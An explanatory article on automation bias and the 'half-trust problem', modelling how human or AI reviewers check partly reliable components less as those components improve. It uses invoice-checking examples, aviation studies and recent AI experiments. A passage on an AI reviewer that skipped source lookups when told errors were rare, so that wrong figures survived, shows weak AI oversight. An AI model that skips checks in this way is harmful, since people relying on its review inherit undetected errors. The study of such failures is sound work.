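# Automation bias and the half-trust problem: how partly reliable AI components fail under human review

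## What automation bias is and what the half-trust problem claims

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own checking. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits, and it now matters wherever a person signs off on the work of software, from medical diagnosis to accounting. It underlies the half-trust problem, the claim that the worst failures come from systems that work well enough for people to rely on them but not well enough to go unchecked. On this view, people check these systems less carefully while errors still occur.

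In an accounts office, for example, software reads each supplier's invoice, fills in the amount, bank account and due date, and passes the entry to a clerk. The clerk compares it with a scan of the original and approves the payment. The software is the component, the automated part that does one step of a task and sometimes gets it wrong. The clerk is the reviewer, who checks the component's output or watches it run. In some newer systems, the reviewer is a second AI model. The component's reliability, r, is the share of cases it handles correctly. The reviewer's detection rate, d, is the share of the component's errors that the reviewer catches. If the software misreads 20 invoices in 1,000, r is 0.98. If the clerk catches 14 of those 20, d is 0.7, and the other six, called escaped errors, result in wrong payments.

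The clerk knows neither number. She judges the software's reliability mostly by the mistakes she notices, so when she checks less, she notices fewer mistakes and sees less reason to increase her checking.

Errors get past the reviewer in two ways. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. Suppose the software also flags invoices that look like duplicates. It fails to flag one, and the clerk pays it, although she would have recognised it if she had been checking for duplicates herself. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong automated recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, the software enters £8,100 for an invoice of £1,800, and the clerk approves the payment with the scanned invoice open beside the entry.

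### Automation bias and complacency

The usual definition of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who in 1996 described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and the definition concerns how a person reaches a decision, whatever the result. A clerk who approves every entry unread shows automation bias even when the software makes no mistakes, while a clerk who compares every figure but misreads a smudged digit has made an ordinary human error. Agreeing with a machine is not in itself a bias, because agreement is nearly always correct if the machine is nearly always right.

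Complacency is the older term, and writers have used it more loosely. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme that NASA runs for American pilots and controllers, defines it as self-satisfaction that can lead to a lack of vigilance based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Gawron, 2019, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*). This definition describes an attitude, and some psychologists have tried to measure complacency as one, using a 20-item questionnaire that includes statements about cash machines.

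Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), described complacency in terms of behaviour instead. They found that most accounts of it share three features: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and this observably affects performance, typically because the person misses a failure or notices it late.

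The second feature is harder to establish, because someone has to say how much checking would have been enough. Strictly, complacency means checking less than the real error rate warrants. A clerk who samples one invoice in fifty, from software that errs once in ten thousand, may be checking at a sensible rate and still miss the one error that matters, so calling her complacent afterwards would be hindsight.

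Researchers first studied the two concepts separately, complacency in people who watch an automated process and automation bias in people who make decisions with an automated aid. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two overlap heavily and that attention is central to both. In their review, complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. In the accounts office, a clerk who skims because the telephone keeps ringing is complacent, while a clerk who treats the figure on the screen as proof of what the company owes shows automation bias. The two can be hard to tell apart because a busy clerk may do both.

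### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

People also refuse automation that would have helped them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a technical report for the US Army, starts from the finding that operators often under-use automated aids as well as over-relying on them. An account of automation bias that considered only excessive trust would therefore lead people to be suspicious of all automation, which also causes harm.

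The vocabulary that most researchers use for this comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. They distinguished four terms.

Use, the neutral term, means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Trust, workload and perceived risk all influence this choice, but Parasuraman and Riley thought use was difficult to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ so much.

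Misuse is overreliance. It leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions, so automation bias and complacency both belong here.

Disuse means neglecting or under-using automation. False alarms commonly cause it, partly because even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is a duplicate, and the software flags every duplicate but also flags one per cent of legitimate invoices. Out of 10,000 invoices it will raise about 110 flags, of which 10 are real. A clerk who finds nothing wrong ten times out of eleven will soon start dismissing the flags. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition was.

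Designers and managers, rather than operators, commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine doesn't. For example, an office abuses automation if it installs invoice software and then gives each clerk six seconds per entry. The clerk's skimming will look like misuse, but the time limit causes it. Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which matters for assigning blame as well as for design.

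One person may move from disuse to misuse, or show both towards different parts of the same system. Gawron summarises a series of simple computer experiments by Riley in which only 35 to 50 per cent of students used an available aid at all. In a follow-on study, however, a third of pilots kept using an aid throughout a period when it was failing.

### From cockpit reports to AI assistants

Concern about these problems emerged in aviation in the 1970s. NASA's reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first three months, most of them from pilots and air traffic controllers. In the first summary, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) warned that increasing automation in the air and on the ground had brought human problems whose potential for serious trouble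 "may not be fully understood". They cited warning and alerting functions, and the effect of automatic information transfer on coordination between people. Because the reports are voluntary, they can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs.

Four years later, *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) sorted accidents and incidents by type. Its catalogue contains most of what researchers have studied since, and the literature has therefore covered both too much reliance on automation and too little from the beginning. Wiener and Curry classed the Eastern Airlines crash of December 1972 as a failure to monitor. The crew, flying near Miami, became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft descended slowly into the ground, although an altitude alert had sounded in the cockpit. Wiener and Curry listed under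 false alarms a crew in Denver who abandoned a take-off at about 150 knots because of a spurious stall warning and ran off the end of the runway. Both pilots had met false stall warnings on take-off before. Their cases of ignored alarms included a captain who continued an approach through three ground-proximity warnings and crossed the runway threshold 61 knots too fast.

Wiener and Curry also printed a letter from a flight training manager who had noticed "a tendency to breed inactivity or complacency" in good first officers after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. His airline doubled their en-route training time when they moved to the older Boeing 707. This is one manager's impression, and Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited such a loss of flying skill. They still suspected that cockpit automation might have gone too far. They were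 concerned with how much of the job to automate, which later discussions have often confused with the separate question of how reliable the automated part should be.

*Human factors of the high technology cockpit*, a NASA paper, reports that the new cockpit systems were highly reliable, as their makers had promised, but many pilots still worried that complacency would affect their performance. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" had meanwhile drawn attention to the people who must take over when a machine fails.

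Jones and Endsley later examined 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992, in work that Gawron reviews. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate and less frequent reason. A missed failure is therefore not by itself evidence that someone trusted the machine too much, because the person may have been busy.

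During the 1990s the research spread from autopilots and alarms to decision aids that recommend a course of action, and from there to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It reports that evidence of the bias in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. In one experiment it cites, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The report adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

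Their account also stretches the concept by including a study in which a chatbot helped people write and shifted their opinions towards its suggestions. A reviewer can check a misread invoice against the scan but has no such reference for an opinion. The detection rate d has a clear meaning only where somebody can tell afterwards which outputs were wrong.

### Three claims in one

The phrase "half-trust problem" is a descriptive label and not an established term in the research literature, where the same ground falls under complacency, misuse and trust in automation. Engineers have their own names for it. tianpan.co's *The Automation Cliff Edge* (2026), a blog post about AI products, argues that partial automation makes people worse at the part left to them and produces "a system where nobody is actually watching". The post adds that research has been clear on this for forty years. That is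 too strong, and one reason is that the idea contains three claims, each of which can be true while the others are false:

- (a) Reviewers catch a smaller share of a component's errors as its reliability rises.
- (b) The number or the cost of escaped errors peaks at some intermediate level of reliability.
- (c) A person with a partly reliable component does worse than the person alone or the component alone.

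Claim (a), which is about the reviewer's behaviour, is that d falls as r rises. An experimenter can test it by giving groups of clerks versions of the software with different error rates and comparing the share of errors each group catches. This is difficult in practice because good components produce few errors to count. At a reliability of 0.99, a clerk who handles 200 invoices will see about two errors.

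Claim (b) is about outcomes, and it does not follow from (a). Suppose the software misreads 100 invoices in 1,000 and the clerk catches 80, so 20 errors escape. An upgrade then cuts the misreadings to 10. Even if the clerk stops checking, only 10 errors escape, so the office is better off despite the weaker review. A smaller upgrade, from 100 misreadings to 50, would leave the office worse off only if the clerk's detection rate fell from 80% to below 60%.

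The number of errors that escape review probably still peaks at some intermediate level of reliability, because clerks would redo every entry from a hopeless component by hand and a perfect component makes no errors. The practical question is whether that peak falls within the range of reliability at which organisations use components. Escaped errors can also do more damage even as their number falls, for instance if the office drops its second signature on large payments because the software has become so good.

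Testing claim (c) requires two control groups, one of people working without the component and one of the component working without people. The claim could mean that the pair does worse than whichever partner is better alone or, more strongly, that it does worse than either alone. Suppose a clerk who types in every invoice by hand makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 invoices. If she instead checks software that misreads 100 of them, and she catches only half of its errors, 50 remain and she would have done better without it. The pair would do worse than the software alone only if she also changed entries that the software had read correctly.

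Accident reports supplied the early evidence, but they cannot settle (b) or (c) because they record cases where person and machine failed together and leave out the errors that either would have made alone. For example, pilots often denounced the ground-proximity warning system, which alerts them when they are flying towards terrain, for its false alarms, and at least one captain kept flying despite its warnings. Yet Wiener and Curry reported a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain after the system became mandatory in 1974.

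## How a component's errors and a reviewer's checks combine

An error takes effect only if the component makes it and the reviewer misses it. The component errs on a share 1 − r of cases, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − d of those errors. The share of all cases that end in an escaped error is therefore

U(r) = (1 − r)(1 − d(r)).

Writing d(r) instead of d lets the detection rate change with reliability, as claim (a) predicts. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same product in a model of workers paid to correct AI output.

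The formula counts every error equally, however serious it is. It also leaves out cases where a clerk changes a correct entry into a wrong one, or notices an error and replaces it with another. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) accounts for the second case by multiplying the detection rate by the chance that the worker's own attempt is right.

If d is fixed, U falls in a straight line as r rises. With d at 0.7, an upgrade that removes ten errors removes three escaped errors. A better component can let more errors through only if the detection rate drops, and drops fast enough. Differentiating U gives the exact condition. Escaped errors increase with reliability wherever

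(1 − r) × (the rate at which d falls as r rises) > 1 − d.

The left side is the harm from weaker review of the remaining errors, and the right side is the benefit from the errors the component no longer makes. For the harm to exceed the benefit, the share of errors the reviewer misses has to grow by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks.

The table uses invented values for 10,000 invoices.

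| Reliability r | Detection rate d | Errors made | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.97 | 0.50 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.995 | 0.20 | 50 | 40 |

From the first row to the second, the software's errors fall by more than two-thirds, but the share the clerk misses rises fivefold, so 50% more errors escape. In the last row she misses 80% of the errors, but the software makes only 50, so 40 escape.

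A large enough upgrade helps even if the clerk stops checking altogether. In the table, 1% of invoices went wrong at a reliability of 0.90, so any upgrade beyond 0.99 would reduce that share even without review. An upgrade to a reliability between 0.90 and 0.99 could increase it if the clerk stopped checking. The better the original review, the wider this range becomes. If the clerk had caught 99% of the errors at 0.90, only 0.1% of invoices would have gone wrong, and an unchecked component would have to reach 0.999 to match that.

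### When checking stops paying

The detection rate can fall without any lapse of attention, simply because checking takes time and the return on it shrinks as errors become rarer. Suppose each check costs the reviewer c and catches a share d of errors, and each escaped error costs her L. A check then prevents an average loss of (1 − r)dL. Checking pays only while that amount exceeds c, so a reviewer who minimises her costs stops when reliability reaches

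r* = 1 − c/(dL).

Suppose a check costs £2, an escaped error costs £100, and a check catches 80% of errors. Once the software's reliability passes 0.975, checking costs more than it saves. At 0.97 the clerk checks every invoice, and 0.6% go wrong. If an upgrade raises reliability to 0.98, she stops checking and 2% go wrong. The upgrade removes a third of the software's errors but more than triples the number that take effect. Without checks, the software needs a reliability of 0.994 to match the old rate of 0.6%.

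Factories faced this switch between checking everything and checking nothing long before AI. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes quality engineer W. Edwards Deming's "all-or-none rule". Under certain conditions, a factory minimises its costs by inspecting either every part in a delivery or none. Baudin (2017) recounts that Deming proposed a tipping point between the two policies in 1986 and denounced sampling a few parts as a waste of money.

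In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua proves a related result for a recruiter who gets a machine's signal about each candidate. The recruiter can spend a fixed amount of effort to learn the truth, and does so only when the signal leaves enough doubt. With a useless machine, the recruiter investigates everyone, so every decision is correct. Every decision is also correct with a perfect machine. Accuracy is lower in between, so it traces a U shape as the machine improves. The left side of the U is high because Dell'Acqua assumes that human effort never fails. He notes that if effort could fail, the curve would look more like a J, with the useless machine giving worse results than the perfect one.

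Both models treat a check as a single act that takes a fixed amount of time, but a clerk could look for longer or shorter, which changes the result. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which every further minute has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. The best checking time then shrinks gradually as the component improves. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to sort out if it escapes. When 10% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft, which catches 92% of errors. When 2% do, it is about four minutes, which catches 58%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error.

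In that model the detection rate falls steeply, as claim (a) predicts, but escaped errors stay level until the component's own error rate drops below 0.85%, without the peak that claim (b) predicts. Until then, a better component saves time but does not make the finished work more accurate. Below 0.85%, nobody checks, and escaped errors fall with every further improvement.

Lijo also tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received short financial briefs containing nine figures and could look up the sources. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of cases. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 10% and above, it always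 checked everything. The reviewer switched abruptly, as in the simpler model, although partial checks were available and would sometimes have lost slightly less time on average. It was following time values written into its instructions, which human reviewers seldom have.

### When more escaped errors mean a worse outcome

A jump in escaped errors does not show that the reviewer made a mistake. The next table gives the average cost per invoice in the worked example if an escaped error costs £100 and if it costs £500. Both columns include £2 for each check.

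| Reliability and policy | Invoices that go wrong | Cost at £100 per error | Cost at £500 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, checked | 0.6% | £2.60 | £5.00 |
| 0.97, unchecked | 3.0% | £3.00 | £15.00 |
| 0.98, checked | 0.4% | £2.40 | £4.00 |
| 0.98, unchecked | 2.0% | £2.00 | £10.00 |

If the clerk bears the full loss of £100, she is right to stop checking after the upgrade. Her total cost per invoice falls from £2.60 to £2.00, whereas it would be £2.40 if she kept checking. More invoices go wrong, but the time she saves is worth more than the extra damage. She checks as much as the error rate warrants, so she is not complacent in the strict sense.

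The outcome changes if the organisation loses £500 per error while the clerk still feels only £100 of it. The organisation's cost then doubles from £5 to £10 per invoice, and checking is worthwhile for it until reliability reaches 0.995. Between 0.975 and 0.995, the clerk's sensible choice is the wrong one for her employer. Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a more general model. A worker who can choose whether to use AI never ends up worse off by her own measure, but the institution can, even when every worker is rational and judges the AI correctly. They also find that a tiny difference in a worker's ability to verify the AI's work can lead her to stop checking it and delegate anyway.

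The penalty needed to keep the clerk checking rises as errors become rarer. It must exceed c/((1 − r)d), which is £125 at a reliability of 0.98 and £2,500 at 0.999. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that bases pay only on the accuracy of the final output, the amount needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the AI's errors vanish. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, it could lead a rational manager to prefer a less reliable system. That preference would make sense only where checking is still worth its cost to the organisation. If each error costs £500, checking is not worth paying for at a reliability of 0.999.

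Even a clerk who bears the whole loss can lose money by misjudging the software's reliability. Suppose its reliability is 0.90 but she believes it is 0.98. She stops checking, and each invoice costs her £10 on average instead of £4. If she makes the opposite mistake and keeps checking software that is 0.98 reliable, she wastes only 40 pence per invoice. Lijo finds a similar imbalance with graded checking. Where errors are common enough that the reviewer still does some checking, underestimating the error rate by a factor of ten costs nearly five times as much as overestimating it by the same factor.

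In another part of the experiment, Lijo told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. When Lijo gave it the true rate, no wrong figures survived. Using the stated time values, the misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later damage.

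Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among projects according to how capable she thinks the AI is. If she judges its capability correctly, a more capable AI always improves the joint result. If she overestimates it, she withdraws too much effort, and over some range the joint result gets worse as the AI gets better. If she underestimates it, the result still improves, but more slowly.

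Finding out the true reliability takes a lot of checking. By the standard calculation, which Lijo applies to AI drafts, the clerk would need about 120 perfect checks in a row that found no errors to be 95% confident that reliability exceeds 0.975. For the organisation's threshold of 0.995, she would need about 600. If the software or the suppliers then change, she has to start the count again.

Rare, very large losses also mislead people about when to stop checking. Suppose that 99 escaped errors in 100 cost £50 each and the hundredth costs £50,000. The average is about £550, which justifies checking until reliability reaches about 0.995. A clerk who has seen only ordinary errors would estimate the loss at £50 and stop checking at 0.95. She might work for years before seeing an error that showed her estimate was too low.

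### Chains of steps

Many tasks have steps that each depend on the ones before. If each step independently has a 0.99 probability of success, and one error ruins the task, a 20-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82. If a reviewer corrects half of the errors at each step, the probability of success rises to 0.995 per step and about 0.90 for the whole task.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this calculation in reverse to find how many steps a job can have before its chance of success falls to one half. If each step has a 0.99 chance of success, the answer is about 69 steps, and at 0.999 it is about 693. Small gains in reliability therefore allow much longer jobs. By the same arithmetic, a single check at the end could be good value. At the earlier costs, checking one step at 0.99 costs £2 and prevents an average loss of 80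 pence. A £2 check of the finished 20-step job would prevent an average loss of about £14.50, provided that it still caught 80% of the faulty jobs.

That condition often doesn't hold, because later steps treat earlier output as fact. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four AI agents that extracted figures from company filings, calculated changes, wrote a report and edited it. They planted 346 wrong numbers after the first step. GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, flagged 72% of them at that point but only 51% in the final text. For example, a wrong cost figure had by then become a percentage increase, and then a sentence about the company's difficulties.

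Singh and Pawar also compared when to check for errors. With no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the end. A check after the last step left 58.4%, while checks at every handover left 16.2%. The comparison exaggerates the importance of timing because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. The fall in GPT-4o's detection rate does not have this flaw, though GPT-4o is an older model and the errors were artificial.

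Real failures show a similar pattern. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The median error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An AI model did the classification, and because the sample excludes successful runs, the figures cannot show how often agents correct themselves.

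An early error can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models became on later turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

When the steps of a job fail from a shared cause, the whole job can be more likely to succeed than if the steps failed independently. If each of 20 steps fails on 1% of jobs, 82% of jobs succeed when the failures are independent, but 99% succeed when bad scans make all 20 steps fail on the same 1% of jobs. A cause of error shared by the component and its reviewer, however, lowers the detection rate, because the reviewer is more likely to miss the errors the component makes. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors together miss 4% if their misses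 are independent, but 20% if they miss the same errors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this overlap among nine language models from seven families, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached a correct majority about 94% of the time, but the panel's majority was correct 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. Kohli calculates that the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The models are now old, and people disagree on many of the questions, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

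*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds overlap even between two different kinds of automated judge. When one model reviews another, d may therefore fall as r rises, even if the reviewer's effort stays the same, because the remaining errors are the ones both models make. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that organisations may not notice, because the share of work that has passed a check can look stable while the share that is sound declines.

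Repetition can still work when errors are not shared. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that broke a task into tiny steps and sampled several answers to each. The method requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one at any step, because voting would then tend to select the wrong answer. If three independent attempts at each step were each 99% reliable, a majority vote would raise the success rate of a 20-step job from 82% to about 99%.

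### Where current AI models fall on the scale

The best current models have error rates in the range where these calculations matter. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

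The reliability range of 0.96 to 0.98 includes the point at which the clerk in the worked example stops checking. That is partly a coincidence, because the example's costs are invented. The questions also don't represent ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, so reliability on everyday tasks of similar difficulty is probably higher.

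The gap between the two scores also shows that errors cluster on particular questions. If each answer had independently had about a 97% chance of being correct, only about 60% of the groups would have produced 16 correct answers in a row. The actual figure was much higher. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Running the same model again would not expose those errors. A second model might not expose them either, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in one group of spatial puzzles.

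People and models have different weaknesses. Individual human testers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models. But across the wider pool of candidate questions, people did best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation, the reverse of the models' order. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. A person can therefore be less accurate than a model overall and still catch many of its errors. However, the testers worked out every answer themselves, while a reviewer sees the model's answer first.

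## How attention leaves a step that usually works

In the models in the previous section, a reviewer decides whether to check. In an office or a cockpit, a reviewer's attention often moves away without such a decision. Reviewers usually have other work, much of which will not get done unless they do it.

On a busy morning, the clerk has 200 invoice entries to approve, a bank statement to reconcile by noon, and suppliers ringing about late payments. The statement stays unreconciled until she works on it, and suppliers ring again if she doesn't answer. But the invoice entries arrive already filled in, and the last few dozen were right. If she spends five seconds on each instead of twenty, she gains 50 minutes, and any harm will appear only weeks later, as a complaint about a wrong payment. She doesn't have to believe the software is perfect to do this, only feel that checking its entries is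 less urgent than answering the phone.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency and automation bias, how people divide their attention between automated and manual tasks depends on the automation's reliability and consistency, their attitudes, and their workload. As long as they notice no failures, neglecting the automated task seems harmless, so they gradually neglect it more. Noticing a failure draws their attention back. Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that favouring the manual tasks can be rational when the automation is highly reliable, although it delays or prevents the discovery of the remaining errors.

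### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main condition, they did three tasks at once. Two were done by hand: keeping a drifting marker on target, as a pilot holds a course, and managing the fuel supply. The third was monitoring the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. An automated routine did most of this, but participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

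The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. It stayed at about 88% for some participants and about 56% for others. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

Participants caught 82% of the malfunctions the automation missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, when people had had time to form a settled view of the automation. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the two manual tasks and left only the monitoring, people caught nearly every malfunction, whether or not the reliability varied. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed most of them when they had other tasks to do and, because the reliability was constant, no reason to keep checking.

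The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so its result does not prove that better automation makes people less watchful, though it is often cited as proof. Testing that claim requires comparing different levels of reliability, as other experiments have done. In this one, the changing routine averaged about 72% reliability, between the two constant settings, so worse automation alone does not explain why the participants who used it caught more failures. A likely explanation is that reviewers never settle into a low rate of checking when a component's performance keeps shifting.

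The single-task condition also helps to explain why an earlier study found no complacency. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, Thackray and Touchstone had people watch simulated air traffic with or without a computer aid that sometimes failed. People with the aid detected conflicts between aircraft about as well as those without it. They had no other task to draw their attention away from monitoring.

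### When the automation fails only once

Participants in the 1993 experiment faced many failures in a session. A pilot or clerk using a reliable component may go for months without one, and might either forget to look for failures or be startled into noticing the first. Molloy and Parasuraman, in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), therefore included only one failure, either early or late in a 30-minute session. Each participant had a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one together with other tasks.

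People with several tasks were more likely to notice the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The same was true of people with the simple task, who had no other work to distract them. Only people with the complex monitoring task on its own did equally well in both periods. Competing work can therefore reduce a reviewer's attention, and monotony appears to do so too. Half an hour without a failure was enough for either to have an effect.

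De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999) tested 20 drivers in a simulator for *Driver behavior in a emergency situation in the automated highway system*. The simulated car controlled itself and travelled in a close-packed line of vehicles. In the emergency, another vehicle merged into the lane ahead and the automation did not respond. The driver had to take over the speed control to avoid following only 0.1 metres behind it. Ten drivers took over and ten did nothing, a result also listed in de Waard's later lecture slides, *Automatisch rijden*.

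It is less clear that those ten had stopped paying attention. Heart rate and the drivers' own ratings indicated that they were less alert and made less effort when the car drove itself, which fits the attentional account. But the drivers also rated the emergency as the riskiest part of the experiment. Some of them may have seen the merging vehicle and waited for the car to brake. That would still be over-reliance, but a warning that made the other vehicle easier to see would not have prevented it. De Waard and colleagues concluded that drivers who must be able to take control after a failure should not have a passive role, and that failures should be conspicuous.

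This also happens to experts. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. With a reliable aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. In a second experiment, the aid was imperfect, and the controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

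That second result fits the stronger form of claim (c), at least for that one conflict, since people with the component did worse than people without it. It does not establish the claim for the whole job, because the reliable aid had clearly helped, and an aid that is usually right might still prevent more conflicts than it causes people to miss.

Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded where the controllers looked. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews this research and reports that controllers who missed the conflict had spent less time looking at the part of the screen that the automation covered. It also lists two other eye-tracking studies with similar results. Eye tracking gives the most direct evidence for the attentional account because it records the checking itself instead of inferring it from the outcome. But this finding is a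 correlation, and the controllers who looked less at the traffic may have had less time to spare because they were slower at their other tasks.

### Looking at a fault without noticing it

Where people look does not fully explain why they miss an automation's failures. In 1997, Duley and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both moved the automated monitoring task to the centre of the screen, so that participants would have it in view while they did their manual work. Participants still missed the failures, according to Merritt and colleagues' summary of the studies.

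A person can therefore look at a display without attending to it. Someone watching a marker to keep it on target can miss a faulty gauge in plain view. Similarly, a clerk who approves £8,100 with the scanned invoice for £1,800 open beside it may have looked at both numbers while thinking about the supplier on the telephone. An office that measures checking by which scans its clerks have opened will overestimate how many they have checked. Eye-tracking has the same limitation, because the number of glances gives only an upper limit on the amount of checking, which may be much lower.

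### Long watches and rare targets

Two other effects also make people miss things, and both occur without any automation.

Vigilance decline is the fall in detection over a long period of watching. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals from submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small, regular steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about one in six double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that, even though watching the pointer was their only task and they had no automated aid to trust.

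Time alone cannot explain the 1993 results, however. People whose automation had constant reliability worked for as long as those whose automation had changing reliability, but the two groups had very different detection rates by the end. People who only monitored did well throughout. The 1996 experiment is more ambiguous, because the fall in detection among people with the simple task looks like ordinary vigilance decline, which may also explain part of the fall among people with several tasks.

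The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long the person has been searching. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, which imitated airport X-ray images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

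People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that observers who missed more of the rare targets also raised fewer false alarms. They had become more willing to answer "nothing there", though their eyesight was no worse.

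Fleck and Mitroff challenged the effect in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007). They suspected that people who had pressed the "absent" key hundreds of times were pressing it again by reflex, and knew at once that they had made a mistake. When participants could correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group also let participants correct their answers, but used harder images that resembled real luggage, and the effect persisted. Reflex presses probably account for some of the misses in fast, simple searches and for fewer when the target is hard to find.

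Professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a screening service, where cancer is very rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists from the same service read the same 100 cases as a separate set, in which half had cancer, they missed 12%.

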